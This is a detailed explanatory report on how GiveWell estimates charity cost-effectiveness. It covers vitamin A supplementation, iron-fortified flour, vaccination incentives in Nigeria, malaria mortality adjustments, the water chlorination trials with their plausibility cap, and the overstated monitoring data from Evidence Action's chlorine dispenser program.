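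In 2023, GiveWell also tested its approach on 18 of the old trials. It used deficiency and causes of death to predict the effect in each trial, and found no relationship between its predictions and the actual results, which it called concerning. The test was not very sensitive, because many of the trials hadn't measured deficiency and GiveWell had to estimate it. Still, the test directly checked whether the adjustment can distinguish places with large effects from places with small ones, and GiveWell found no sign that it can.

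GiveWell may have left out an important factor, the frequency of vitamin A doses. Children in the trials got doses anywhere from once a week to once every ten months, and more frequent doses seemed to prevent more deaths. The pattern was not statistically significant, but GiveWell thinks it is probably real, partly because it makes biological sense. Campaigns today usually give a dose every six months.

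Another possibility is that supplements do less now, for reasons nobody has identified. *Is routine vitamin A supplementation still justified for children in Nepal* pools the two trials published since 2000 and estimates that supplements reduce deaths by only 4%, with a range that includes no effect. Almost all the participants were in DEVTA, the huge Indian trial whose delivery GiveWell has doubts about, so this is weaker evidence that the effect has declined than two independent trials would be.

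In *Podcast Episode 27* (April 2026), GiveWell says it now expects vitamin A supplements to reduce deaths by 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still estimates that its latest grant to Helen Keller Intl is 25 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, partly because it can choose places where children are more likely to benefit.

That choice depends on knowing where children are deficient. For the countries in the 2024 report, the most recent national surveys were done between 1997 and 2011, and GiveWell had to guess how far deficiency had fallen since. In GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl* (2025), cost-effectiveness estimates for the places in that grant ranged from 7x in Burkina Faso to 79x in Niger. GiveWell funded Burkina Faso even though it was slightly below the 8x bar at the time, partly because a 2020 survey there had found high deficiency on two measures. In Nigeria, the same two measures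 gave conflicting results, and GiveWell doesn't fully understand why.

New surveys would help, but as of December 2025 GiveWell had not paid for any because they cost a lot compared with the grants they would inform. In August 2025, it did recommend $9,860 for a researcher at the University of Basel to find out whether a study could measure how adding vitamin A to food affects child mortality.

### Reasoning from how a program works

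Dan Brown, a senior fellow at GiveWell, gave a more encouraging example in a talk. Fortify Health, a charity in India, helps millers add iron to wheat flour to reduce anemia. GiveWell had a review of 18 trials of iron-fortified food and wanted to know whether Fortify Health's flour would work as well as the food in those trials.

GiveWell's researchers calculated how much extra iron people had eaten in each trial. The average was 1,903 milligrams a year, and they expected Fortify Health's customers to eat only 67% as much. But iron has to reach the blood to do any good, and Fortify Health uses a compound that people absorb about 2.3 times as well as ferrous sulfate, one of the compounds in the trials. After allowing for absorption, GiveWell expected Fortify Health's customers to take up 167% as much iron as the people in the trials, so adjusting only for the amount eaten would have moved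 the estimate in the wrong direction.

Even this was incomplete, because tea interferes with iron absorption and GiveWell did not know how much tea either group drank. GiveWell had less information when it studied whether GiveDirectly's cash transfers hurt people in neighboring villages by pushing up prices. The effect depends on how easily goods move between markets and on where people live, and GiveDirectly did not record the locations of households it wasn't paying. GiveWell settled on a 5% reduction, which Brown described as a subjective guess.

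Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster argue for this kind of reasoning in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017). They would break a program into steps and use local data to check whether the conditions for each step hold. They think it is a mistake to ask only whether the program as a whole will work in another country. Evidence about how people behave can then come from trials in many countries. In one of their examples, small rewards for vaccination should help if parents are willing to vaccinate their children but keep putting it off, and if the clinic has vaccines when parents arrive.

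### A charity with its own trial

New Incentives has better evidence than most charities because the research organization IDinsight tested the charity's own program of payments for vaccination in northern Nigeria. GiveWell therefore did not have to guess whether New Incentives could match another organization's results. GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2024) reports that the randomized trial, run between 2017 and 2020, found that the program raised coverage of key vaccines by 14 to 21 percentage points.

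But the trial covered only three states, and New Incentives has since expanded to others. GiveWell at first used the same 22-point gain everywhere. In 2023, it replaced this with a rule based on how many children were unvaccinated to begin with. Without the program, about 64% of infants in the trial states would have gone unvaccinated. After weighting vaccines by how many deaths they prevent, GiveWell put the gain at 21 points, or about a third of that 64%. It assumes that the program reaches a third of unvaccinated children in every state. In Sokoto, where 77% were unvaccinated to begin with, that means a gain of about 26 points.

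GiveWell compared the rule with trials of similar programs elsewhere. In Kenya, where 82% of children were already fully vaccinated, the rule predicts a gain of about 6 percentage points, and researchers found 4 to 8. In Zimbabwe, with 70% vaccinated, it predicts about 10, and researchers found 6. In Indian villages with 6% fully vaccinated, it predicts 31 and the actual gain was 33, but those villages also got regular vaccination camps, which raised coverage even without rewards. The rule seems roughly right, though it may overestimate the gain where coverage is already high. GiveWell doubts that such places would meet its bar anyway.

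The program has also changed since the trial. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) compares the trial with the period from March 2020 to December 2023. In both periods, 89% of infants stayed in the program long enough for a key third dose, but payments in the later period were worth only 77% as much in real terms. Clinics ran out of at least one of the directly rewarded vaccines in 10.9% of sessions, up from 6%. By 2024, GiveWell expected gains of 9 to 18 points, depending on the state. It still had to rely on research from elsewhere to estimate how well the vaccines prevent deaths, and it lists whether they work less well in Nigeria among its main uncertainties.

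### When local data are mostly noise

Adjusting for local conditions can make an estimate worse if the local data are poor. GiveWell described two such mistakes in December 2023.

GiveWell lowers its estimate of how well nets work to account for mosquitoes that survive the insecticide on them. Researchers test for resistance by exposing mosquitoes to insecticide and counting how many die. In many countries, the share that die ranges from 0% to 100% across tests. GiveWell had averaged all the tests in each country, which led it to cut the effect of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. That difference alone made nets look about twice as effective in Nigeria, and GiveWell said it might have been steering money away from Chad as a result.

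Mosquitoes near the border are unlikely to differ that much, so results from one country should count as evidence about the other. If GiveWell had moved each figure halfway toward the average of the two, the cuts would have been about 48% and 25%, and nets would have looked about 1.4 times as effective in Nigeria. Halfway is arbitrary, but researchers have built statistical models that estimate how much weight to give results from nearby places, and GiveWell considered using one.

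The other mistake concerned rotavirus, a cause of diarrhea that infants can be vaccinated against. GiveWell divided estimated rotavirus deaths by estimated diarrhea deaths in each region to find the share that the vaccine could prevent. The result was 2% in Bihar, India (195 of 11,546 deaths) and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria (3,857 of 10,839). GiveWell found the gap implausible, especially because India gives the vaccine routinely. Correcting it would probably not have changed much, because rotavirus is only one of several diseases that childhood vaccination programs prevent. But splitting data by age, region and disease leaves less data behind each estimate, and a funder that picks the places with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones where the estimate is too high.

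### Where the death rates come from

The rotavirus figures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which produces the Global Burden of Disease estimates that GiveWell long relied on for death rates. These estimates come from models, which have little data for many of the countries where GiveWell works. GiveWell's *Guidance on Burden* (2025) explains that estimates of total child deaths depend heavily on surveys that ask women about every child they have had. To estimate causes of death, researchers often use "verbal autopsies", in which relatives describe the symptoms and a doctor or an algorithm picks the most likely cause. GiveWell believes that Chad has had no recent verbal autopsies, so estimates of its malaria deaths must draw partly on data from countries that seem similar.

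Different models can therefore give very different answers. A United Nations group put malaria deaths among young children in Chad at about 2.5 times IHME's figure, and another UN group put maternal deaths in Nigeria at 3.5 times IHME's figure. IHME's figures also change between editions. Its estimates of vitamin A deficiency changed so much between the 2017 and 2019 editions that GiveWell kept using the 2017 edition for deficiency while using the 2019 edition for deaths. Switching from the 2019 to the 2021 edition then substantially lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of vitamin A supplements. IHME's 2023 edition followed in October 2025, with *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025).

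In March 2025, GiveWell published a new policy of giving similar weight to IHME, the UN group and good recent surveys. It also tells its researchers to look into strange results, ask people who know the area, and average over larger regions or several years when data are noisy. GiveWell had already begun to work this way, and it estimates that using several sources for its 2024 grants led it to make about $34 million in grants it would otherwise have rejected and to reject about $14 million it would otherwise have made. Most of the additional money went to malaria programs in Chad.

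GiveWell's guidance shows how it now estimates yearly malaria mortality among children from one month to five years old:

| Step | Chad | Nigeria (some states) | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHME's national estimate | 0.15% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Other data sources | +72% | +14% | 0% |
| Difference between the target area and the country | +20% | 0% | −8% |
| Deaths that malaria causes indirectly | +77% | +64% | +73% |
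| Seasonal malaria medicine | −9% | −10% | 0% |
| Malaria vaccines | −3% | −13% | −3% |
| Higher mortality if there were no nets | +42% | +47% | +56% |
| Final estimate | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.24% |

IHME's mortality estimate for Chad is less than half its estimate for Nigeria, but after GiveWell's adjustments the two figures are about equal. The adjustments raise Chad's figure to more than four times IHME's estimate, so they affect the result at least as much as that estimate does.

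Simple comparisons can show when such a chain of adjustments has gone wrong. GiveWell once estimated that without nets, malaria would kill 0.67% of young children a year in Lagos and 0.19% in Borno. This surprised its researchers because malaria is usually worse in northern Nigeria, where Borno is. They also noticed that their numbers implied malaria caused, directly or indirectly, about 90% of child deaths in Lagos. IHME attributed about half of those deaths directly to malaria, and GiveWell added 75% to that figure for indirect deaths, as it did everywhere. If the direct share had been above 57%, the total share attributed to malaria would have exceeded 100%. After GiveWell fixed this and other problems, its estimates were 0.36% for Lagos and 0.52% for Borno.

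Averaging several sources gives some protection against an error in any one model, but less than if the sources were independent, because IHME and the UN group draw on many of the same surveys and verbal autopsies. GiveWell suspects that the models disagree partly because data is scarce, and it has said it may pay for new surveys and studies of causes of death.

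## Water chlorination and the limit on plausible effects

In GiveWell's model of water chlorination, the largest benefit is preventing deaths among children under five. Before 2020, GiveWell thought chlorination prevented about 3% of those deaths. By 2022 it had pooled trial results suggesting 14%, and nobody could fully explain why the effect should be so large. GiveWell still used the trial figure, but reduced it and set an upper limit, which it calls a plausibility cap. It based the cap on what researchers know about causes of death, not on the trials that measured the effect.

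### Inferring deaths from diarrhea

Chlorine kills most of the bacteria and viruses in drinking water, so it should prevent diarrhea. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) cites a Cochrane review that found a 23% reduction in diarrhea cases. In the poorest countries, gut infections cause about 14.5% of deaths among children under five. If chlorination prevents the same share of these deaths as it does of diarrhea cases, total deaths in this age group fall by 23% of 14.5%, or about 3.3%.

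GiveWell reasoned this way until 2020. The program it had in mind was Dispensers for Safe Water, in which the charity Evidence Action puts tanks of chlorine beside wells in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, and people add a dose to their containers before filling them. With a 3% reduction in deaths, the program looked about as good as cash transfers, which was not good enough. After seeing the new trial evidence, GiveWell put it at four to eight times as good as cash and in January 2022 recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million. (GiveWell decided in 2026 not to renew it.)

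### Why researchers pooled the trials

Researchers had run dozens of trials of water treatment, but nearly all were designed to measure diarrhea, which is common, and were far too small to detect an effect on deaths. If 10% of children have diarrhea at any one time and chlorine cuts that by 23%, the standard formula gives a sample of about 2,400 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1.7% of children die each year and chlorine cuts that by 14%, a one-year trial needs about 43,000 in each group for the same chance. It needs even more if researchers assign whole villages to a group, as they often do.

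Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023), in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, got around this by combining trials. They found 52 that met their criteria and asked the researchers behind each one how many children had died. Many had never collected the data or no longer had it, and some did not reply. Seventeen trials had usable numbers, and Kremer and colleagues dropped two of them because of contamination in the control group. (GiveWell helped to fund this work.)

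The remaining 15 trials had 25,300 participants. In the groups with treated water, 170 of 11,701 children died, compared with 339 of 13,599 in the control groups. Those totals suggest a reduction of about 42%, but they lump together trials of different lengths in places with different death rates. Comparing the groups within each trial and then averaging gave 28% lower odds of death with one statistical method and 30% with another. (The odds are deaths divided by survivors. When few children die, a fall in the odds is almost the same as a fall in the risk.)

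The 95% interval around the 28% estimate ran from 8% to 45%. Only three of the trials showed a clear effect on their own. For a new program elsewhere, Kremer and colleagues predicted a 25% reduction, with a range from a 71% reduction to a 50% increase. In a later version of the paper, which covers 18 trials, they report 24% to 27% lower odds and predict 23% lower odds for a new study.

### What the reviewers objected to

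GiveWell hired two outside experts to review an early draft, and *Answering some questions about water quality programs* (Kaplan, 2022) describes both as "fairly skeptical". Thomas Clasen, who runs water trials, objected that the treatments were too different to average. Two of the trials used filters and one protected springs from contamination. Four of the twelve chlorination trials also used a powder that settles dirt and chlorine-resistant parasites out of the water. Some households also got covered storage containers or handwashing lessons. Clasen also suspected that fieldworkers had asked families about deaths without checking any records.

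Megan Higgs, a statistician, thought the true uncertainty was larger than the published interval, especially for predicting the effect of a future program. The interval doesn't account for how the 15 trials came to be the ones with data.

Death counts are missing for 35 of the 52 trials. If researchers were more likely to keep and share death counts that looked good for water treatment, the pooled effect is too large. Kremer and colleagues found no sign of this, but statistical tests for such bias are weak with so few trials. In a 2022 draft, they calculated that the effect would be a 17% reduction if the bias existed. The trials with death counts found about the same effect on diarrhea as the trials without them, which is some evidence against the bias. Kremer and colleagues also added 15 imaginary trials with no effect to their data, and the result stayed statistically significant. This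 is only limited reassurance, because the imaginary trials were short, and short trials carry little weight because few children die in them.

Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024), in *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, found further problems in a later draft. It left out two trials that seemed eligible, and in both, more children had died with water treatment than without it, though the numbers were small. Half of the individual trial estimates had changed noticeably since the first draft, without explanation. The effect on deaths was not significant in trials that followed children for more than a year. But Sharma Waddington and Masset agreed that counting deaths is better than relying on reports of diarrhea, since parents may forget or misreport an illness but are very unlikely to misreport a child's death.

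### GiveWell's five trials

GiveWell responded to its reviewers by pooling the data again with stricter rules. It kept only trials that used chlorine without filters or settling powder and followed children for at least a year. It gave more weight to precise trials and to those that resembled the programs it might fund. The five remaining trials together showed a 14% reduction in child deaths, with a 95% interval from a 32% reduction to a 10% increase. GiveWell has since revised the figure to 12%, which Crossett and Bradwell's *Research Strategy* describes as GiveWell's working estimate.

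Three large trials have 97% of the weight, and they individually found reductions ranging from 6% to 17%. GiveWell thinks this protects the estimate from publication bias, as with the large vitamin A trials.

GiveWell left out one study that met the rules, *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* by Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues. The study found that four years of free chlorine in rural Kenya cut child deaths by 63%. GiveWell calculated that the program had raised the share of households using chlorine by at most 18 percentage points. If only those households benefited, their children's deaths must have fallen by at least 63% ÷ 0.18, or 350%, which is impossible. Even the low end of the study's confidence interval implies that clean water prevented 72% of those children's deaths from all causes.

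This is a strong reason to think chance inflated the result, but a weaker reason to leave the study out. Cochrane's handbook for such reviews warns against excluding studies because of their results. If a funder removes implausibly good results and keeps implausibly bad ones, its average will be too low. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, whose critique won a prize in a GiveWell contest, put the study back in and got a 19% reduction instead of 14%, although the study received only 5% of the weight.

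### Using a result that is not statistically significant

GiveWell's interval includes the possibility that chlorination increases deaths. The five trials alone would leave roughly a one in nine chance of that. When a reader asked about this in 2022, GiveWell replied that it knew of no plausible way for chlorination to kill children in these places, and had good reason to think that chlorination prevents diarrhea and that diarrhea kills. It was therefore already confident that chlorination saves lives, and needed the trials only to estimate how many. A noisy direct measurement can still be the best one available for that purpose. GiveWell added that this uncertainty was not unusual for its models, and gave deworming as an example.

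The argument justifies ignoring the conventional threshold for significance, but it gives little support for 14% in particular. If the true reduction were only 3.3%, as GiveWell used to think, trials this noisy would still show 14% or more about one time in six. GiveWell also relies on the diarrhea evidence to rule out an increase in deaths, so it should presumably use the same evidence to estimate the size of the reduction.

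The three large trials also fit this reasoning badly, because none found that water treatment clearly reduced diarrhea. In the Kenyan trial, fewer than a quarter of households were still using the chlorine in the second year. If the treatment hardly changed how often children got diarrhea, it is surprising that it prevented 6% to 17% of deaths. Parents' reports of diarrhea may be too unreliable to show a real improvement, or chlorine may mainly prevent the most severe cases. But the reduction in deaths could also be partly luck, or the result of other help that families got in the trials, for which GiveWell makes a separate downward adjustment.

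### The Mills-Reincke phenomenon

Where gut infections cause about 15% of child deaths, chlorination could prevent 14% of child deaths only by preventing nearly all deaths from gut infections or by also preventing deaths from other causes. An old argument for the second possibility rests on what happened after Lawrence, Massachusetts, and Hamburg began filtering their water in 1893. Hiram Mills, an engineer in Lawrence, and J. J. Reincke, Hamburg's health officer, each noticed that total deaths fell by far more than deaths from typhoid, the disease they expected clean water to prevent. Public health writers later named this the Mills-Reincke phenomenon.

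The likely explanation is that repeated diarrhea leaves a child malnourished and weak, and the child then dies of something else, such as pneumonia. Official statistics list each death under one cause, so that death would appear under pneumonia even if clean water could have prevented it. GiveWell makes a similar assumption about malaria when it adds indirect deaths to the official count.

GiveWell found eight studies relevant to this, most of them about American, European and Japanese cities around 1900, and seven supported it. In a larger set of studies, the median reduction in deaths under five after a city improved its water was about 12%, close to GiveWell's figure. But individual results ranged from a 54% reduction to an 8% increase, and cities were changing in many other ways at the time.

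In the best-known of these studies, published in 2005, David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that clean water had cut infant deaths in American cities by 46%. Other economists later found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the data contained copying errors. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filtering on infant deaths by about two thirds. GiveWell reviewed the dispute and largely sided with the critics.

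Modern evidence is mixed too. Of four water trials that recorded respiratory illness, two found less of it among children with treated water, but the families in one of those two had also received cleaner stoves. Five of the six trials that measured children's growth found no improvement, though most of the five had not reduced diarrhea either. Clean water probably prevents some deaths from other diseases, but this evidence can't show whether it prevents enough to explain a 14% reduction.

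### How the cap works

GiveWell turned the Mills-Reincke phenomenon into a limit by making a deliberately generous assumption. It supposes that chlorination reduces deaths from every infectious disease and nutritional deficiency by the same percentage as it reduces diarrhea. Więcek (2023), in *A few comments on cost-effectiveness of water quality interventions*, writes the cap as:

cap = S × (1 − RR) × IV × EV

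| Term | Meaning | Dispensers in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| S | Share of child deaths from causes that clean water could conceivably affect | 68.6% |
| 1 − RR | Reduction in diarrhea, where RR is the risk with treated water divided by the risk without it | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 |
| IV | Internal validity adjustment for doubts about the diarrhea trials | 0.9 |
| EV | External validity adjustment, here only for adherence, the share of people who use the chlorine | 0.49 |

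S includes half of one category of newborn deaths, an assumption GiveWell calls very rough. The 0.9 is also a rough guess that GiveWell says it has not thought much about.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 5.7%, or 5.6% in GiveWell's spreadsheet, which uses less rounded inputs. GiveWell's estimate for this program based on the trials was 6.1%, after it adjusted the 14% for low use of the dispensers and other differences. It used the lower figure, 5.6%, so the cap removed about 8% of the effect, much less than the earlier adjustments. For in-line chlorination, in which a device on the pipe or tank adds the chlorine automatically, the cap lowered the estimate for Kenya from 13% to 11%.

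GiveWell also asked three health researchers whether its results of 6% to 11% were believable. All three thought so, although Robert Black of Johns Hopkins put 11% near the upper limit. Another, Stephen Luby, co-authored the pooled analysis, so his view was not independent of it.

A cap is easy to understand and can catch absurd results, but it can only lower an estimate, so it does nothing about one that is too low. GiveWell also treats the cap as exact, although every input is uncertain. Some errors affect both the trial estimate and the cap. If GiveWell overestimates how many people use the dispensers, for example, both are too high, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

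In a 2023 reply to Więcek, the researcher who built the model wrote that GiveWell's current estimates were below their caps, so the caps no longer changed any results.

### Averaging the evidence instead

Romer and Romer Present thought GiveWell should combine the two kinds of evidence rather than use one to limit the other. Their statistical model estimates the reduction in deaths twice, once using the mortality trials and once using data on diarrhea, then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one.

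Romer and Romer Present mainly changed S. GiveWell had used 68.6% as the maximum plausible value. They used 42% as their best guess and described the uncertainty with a bell curve, with GiveWell's figure two standard deviations above the middle. For the Kenyan dispensers, they estimated a reduction of about 3.5% from the diarrhea evidence and about 8% from the mortality trials. The 3.5% estimate had a much narrower range of uncertainty, so they gave it about three quarters of the weight and got a combined estimate of 4.6%.

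Więcek, another co-author of the pooled analysis, agreed that averaging was better than capping. But in *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), he questioned giving most of the weight to indirect evidence when researchers had measured deaths directly. He reran the model with different beliefs about S:

| Belief about S, the share of deaths that clean water could affect | Reduction in child deaths |
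|---|---|
| Bell curve around 42% (Romer and Romer Present) | 4.6% |
| Same center, but extreme values more likely | 5.1% |
| Anything from 10% to 75%, all equally likely | 5.1% |
| Bell curve around 42%, twice as wide | 5.5% |
| Narrow bell curve around 68% | 6.8% |

The fourth row uses the same best guess for S as the first, but with more uncertainty, which shifts weight toward the mortality trials and brings the result almost back to GiveWell's 5.6%. Więcek also pointed out that the two estimates are not independent, because the trials that counted deaths had also measured diarrhea. When he allowed for a strong correlation between the estimates, the 4.6% figure rose to just over 5%.

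So the answer depends on how confident one is about S, and there is hardly any data to settle that. Więcek did not claim to know the right value, and said he might be biased toward the direct evidence because he knew it better. His results are still a good reason not to treat 4.6% as a correction of GiveWell's figure. Averaging does have the advantage of making the choice visible. With a cap, GiveWell gives the diarrhea evidence no weight until the trial estimate exceeds the cap, and then that evidence determines the answer.

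All of these estimates fall within GiveWell's range. In September 2025, GiveWell guessed that the dispensers had reduced child deaths by about 6% across the three countries, with a 50% chance that the true figure was between 3% and 10%.

### The trial that nobody has run

A large enough trial would make much of this argument unnecessary, and GiveWell has been trying to arrange one since 2022. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago* (2023) explains a first grant of $1.8 million, which paid for a small trial of chlorine vouchers in Kenya and a search for sites in India and Nigeria. The researchers hoped to design a study that could detect a roughly 5% reduction in deaths. GiveWell estimated that the information from a $10 million trial would be worth 12 times as much as giving the same amount as cash, because the result could redirect a large amount of later funding.

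GiveWell estimated a 60% chance that it would fund the full trial by September 2023, but it did not. In January 2024 it added $896,000 for more preparation and again estimated a 60% chance, this time by September 2024. That deadline also passed without a trial.

The main obstacle was a smaller than expected difference in chlorine use between the treatment and control groups. If the difference is half as large, the effect on deaths is also about half as large, and the trial needs roughly four times as many children to detect it.

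In May 2025 GiveWell tried again with different researchers. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley* (2025) describes a $2.1 million grant for a pilot of in-line chlorination in two Nigerian states. People get the chlorine without having to do anything, so the difference in use should be larger. Part of the money pays for taste tests, because villagers in the Indian state of Odisha had complained that chlorinated water stopped a popular rice dish from fermenting. The researchers are due to submit a draft proposal for the full trial by January 2027, and GiveWell estimates a 60% chance that it will fund the trial by November 2027.

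In September 2025 GiveWell still did not know whether a trial that could measure deaths was feasible. The pilot will test water for chlorine and *E. coli* bacteria, according to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah (2026), but it won't measure deaths. Its planned start was delayed from November 2025 to May 2026, and it is due to finish in December 2027, a month after the deadline in GiveWell's forecast.

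Another study in Kenya may provide some evidence sooner. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Drinking Water Chlorination and Child Survival in Rural Kenya*, the researchers planned to find about 22,000 women who had been pregnant during or shortly before an earlier chlorine program and ask whether any of their children had died. Decentrialz, a similar website, lists the study as completed. When GiveWell reviewed the dispensers in September 2025, it used findings on chlorine use from a Kenyan study of water treatment and child survival but reported no results on deaths.

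## Monitoring data and the chlorine dispensers program

Even if a large trial settled how many deaths chlorinated water prevents, GiveWell would still need to know how many people drink it. It gets that number from monitoring data, which a charity collects while it runs a program, often by visiting a sample of households. GiveWell uses these data to estimate how many people a program reaches and how many of them use what it offers (adherence). It also combines the data with the charity's accounts to calculate the cost per person.

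For chlorine dispensers, the calculation is roughly:

cost per user = total cost ÷ (people who collect water at a dispenser × share of them who chlorinate it)

Suppose a program costs $3 million a year and a million people collect water at its dispensers. If an estimated half of them add chlorine, the program costs $6 per user each year. If the true share is only 15%, which is 30% of the estimate, it costs $20 per user, or 3.3 times as much. The later steps in the spreadsheet multiply the number of users by the effect on deaths and the moral weights, so the final result also falls to 30% of what it was.

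The loss can be even larger, because some people would have treated their water without the program. In 2025, GiveWell estimated that about 9% of people in Uganda and Malawi would have done so. If monitoring shows that 56% of people have treated water, the program seems to have added 47 percentage points, but if the true figure is 17%, it has added only 8, about a sixth as much.

### A grant that seemed to be on track

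When GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action's dispensers in January 2022, it estimated the grant's cost-effectiveness at 7x overall, with Malawi highest (8x to 9x) and Kenya lowest (4x). Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers in Uganda and Malawi, almost exactly as planned. By the end of 2023 it was running about 53,000 in the three countries and had spent 8% less than budgeted.

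The monitoring also looked good. About every three months, Evidence Action's staff made unannounced visits to randomly chosen water points. The local volunteer who looks after each dispenser, called a promoter, helped list the households that collected water there. The staff member then picked four of these households at random and tested a sample of each one's stored drinking water for chlorine. In 2023, 56% of the households tested positive, compared with GiveWell's forecast of 55%.

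GiveWell had reviewed the monitoring protocol before making the grant, and Evidence Action adopted some of its suggestions. GiveWell also cut the number of users in its model by 10% in case the data were too optimistic. It published 13 forecasts about the grant, including one that chlorine use in the new areas would be close to use in the old ones. GiveWell scored that forecast as correct using Evidence Action's own monitoring data, so the score could not have revealed that the data were wrong.

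### What the outside checks found

The first warning came from the Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago, which was working on the Kenyan study of water treatment and child survival. Some of the study's villages had dispensers. In March 2024, the lab and Evidence Action shared an analysis implying that those villages had only 33% as many users as routine monitoring indicated. The comparison was poor because the data came from 2019 to 2021, partly during the pandemic, and the two groups had used different methods.

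Evidence Action ran a fairer test in 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Its own staff did their usual monitoring while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. Evidence Action concluded that about 566,000 people in Kenya were using the dispensers, roughly 40% fewer than its earlier estimate of 898,000. In a 2026 podcast, GiveWell puts the drop at 60%, perhaps confusing it with the share that remained. Slightly more people had access to a dispenser than Evidence Action had thought, but only about 24% of households were using the chlorine, compared with its earlier estimate of 44%. One of the large mortality trials, also in Kenya, had found similarly low use years earlier.

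In September 2025, GiveWell published a lookback on the grant, comparing its results with GiveWell's forecasts. GiveWell had no independent data for Uganda and Malawi, so it guessed that the number of users there was 25% below earlier estimates. That lowered its estimate of the whole grant's cost-effectiveness from 7x to 5x, and its estimate of deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 from about 2,300 to 1,900. GiveWell called the guess extremely rough, and the actual shortfall turned out to be much larger than 25%.

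GiveWell had already paid for a better test. Its *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys* (2025) describes grants of about $926,000 for surveys of about 5,100 households in 160 villages in Uganda and Malawi. Around 40 of the villages had in-line chlorination instead of dispensers. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, did a full census and also repeated Evidence Action's routine procedure in the same villages. If outsiders got the same result from the routine procedure as from the census, the procedure would be sound, and the problem would lie in how Evidence Action's staff had carried it out.

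The surveys found that most of the supposed users were not using the chlorine. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* puts the number of users at roughly 2 million instead of 5 million. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* (2026) reports that about 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than its monitoring had indicated. A fall from 5 million to 2 million is only 60%, but GiveWell also says that the true number was below 2 million and about a third of the old one, which is closer to Evidence Action's figure. The 5 million looks a little high for two countries, because the routine data for 2023 gave 5.1 million for all three.

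### Why the monitoring was so far off

GiveWell thinks five or six errors compounded. Five errors that each inflate a result by 27% are enough to make it 3.3 times too high.

The choice of households was probably one of the biggest problems. Evidence Action relied on promoters to list households because a census around more than 50,000 water points would have cost too much, but their lists tended to leave out people who didn't use the dispenser. Staff also drew the random sample on paper, so nobody could check later whether they had visited the households they drew or had gone next door when nobody was home. In the routine monitoring, 66% of households said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey. If people were equally honest in both, the choice of households alone made use look 2.2 times as high as it was.

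The chlorine test was also prone to error. A surveyor adds a chemical that turns chlorinated water pink, then matches the shade by eye to a color wheel. The shade looks different against the sky than against trees, and about 40% of the positive results in the independent survey were at the faintest shade on the wheel. Digital meters are more accurate, but the wheels cost about 80% less. After Evidence Action began requiring photos of the tests in 2025, the share of positive results fell by 20 percentage points. If the share had been near 56% before, it fell to about 36%, which would mean that misreadings had inflated it by a factor of about 1.6. Together with the factor of 2.2 from the choice of households, that would account for the whole gap. This calculation is rough, partly because staff who must send photos may also become more careful about which houses they visit.

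The surveyors who read the color wheel worked for Evidence Action, which also ran the program. GiveWell says there was no fraud, but a surveyor who hoped the program was working could have inflated the results by recording doubtful samples as pink.

To check its data, Evidence Action had supervisors phone 5% to 10% of the households and analysts look at locations, times and unusual patterns of answers. These checks could confirm that somebody had visited a house and asked the questions, but not that the house was typical or that its water contained chlorine.

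GiveWell and Evidence Action explain the failure somewhat differently. GiveWell staff say in the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that departures from the written protocol caused most of the gap. Evidence Action puts more weight on the protocol's design, especially the lack of independence. Both can be right, since a protocol that works only if staff never take shortcuts is a weak one. But if departures from the protocol were the main cause, outsiders might get good data from the old procedure without paying for a census.

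### Why so few people used the chlorine

Better monitoring would have revealed the low use of the dispensers sooner but would not have increased it. Evidence Action estimates that about 30% of the dispensers in the independent survey had no chlorine. It hasn't determined how much of this was due to broken parts, supply problems or its system for refilling the dispensers.

Empty dispensers can't be the whole explanation. Even if nobody near an empty dispenser chlorinated their water, filling them all would have raised use by only about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), assuming people there then behaved like everybody else. Use would still have been less than half of what the monitoring had shown. The survey also found some families who chlorinated their water even though the dispenser was empty, and others who didn't even though it was full.

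Habit therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. People have to turn a valve every time they fetch water, for years, and some dislike the taste or smell of chlorine. GiveWell says it doesn't have a very satisfying answer yet.

### What GiveWell and Evidence Action did next

GiveWell had already decided in August 2024 not to renew its funding for Kenya, mainly because its funding bar had risen. By February 2026 it had also decided not to renew its funding for Uganda and Malawi. It estimated that the cost-effectiveness of a new grant there would be about 2x, below its bar of 8x.

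Evidence Action is phasing out 56% of its program in Kenya and 45% in Uganda. It will also close its Malawi program, which has about 16,200 dispensers, over 24 months. It requires its programs to cost less than $690 for each year of healthy life they save. It estimates that the part of the Ugandan program it is keeping costs $618 and the Malawi program costs $1,061. GiveWell had expected the money to do the most good in Malawi, so because of the bad data it may have misjudged where to work as well as how much good the whole program would do.

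GiveWell still thinks the 2022 grant was reasonable given what it knew, but says it should have been more skeptical of the monitoring. It had the protocols, which showed that Evidence Action's own staff would read the color wheels. The independent surveys cost about 1.4% as much as the original grant. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, now thinks such a check was obviously worth the money, and says GiveWell lacked the staff to arrange one earlier.

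All of GiveWell's recent water grants include outside surveys. GiveWell is still paying for tests of dispensers by four other organizations, three in Nigeria and one in Ethiopia. It was also considering a pilot with Evidence Action in northern Nigeria, where so many more children die of disease that the program might meet the cost-effectiveness bar even with low use.

### How other programs compare

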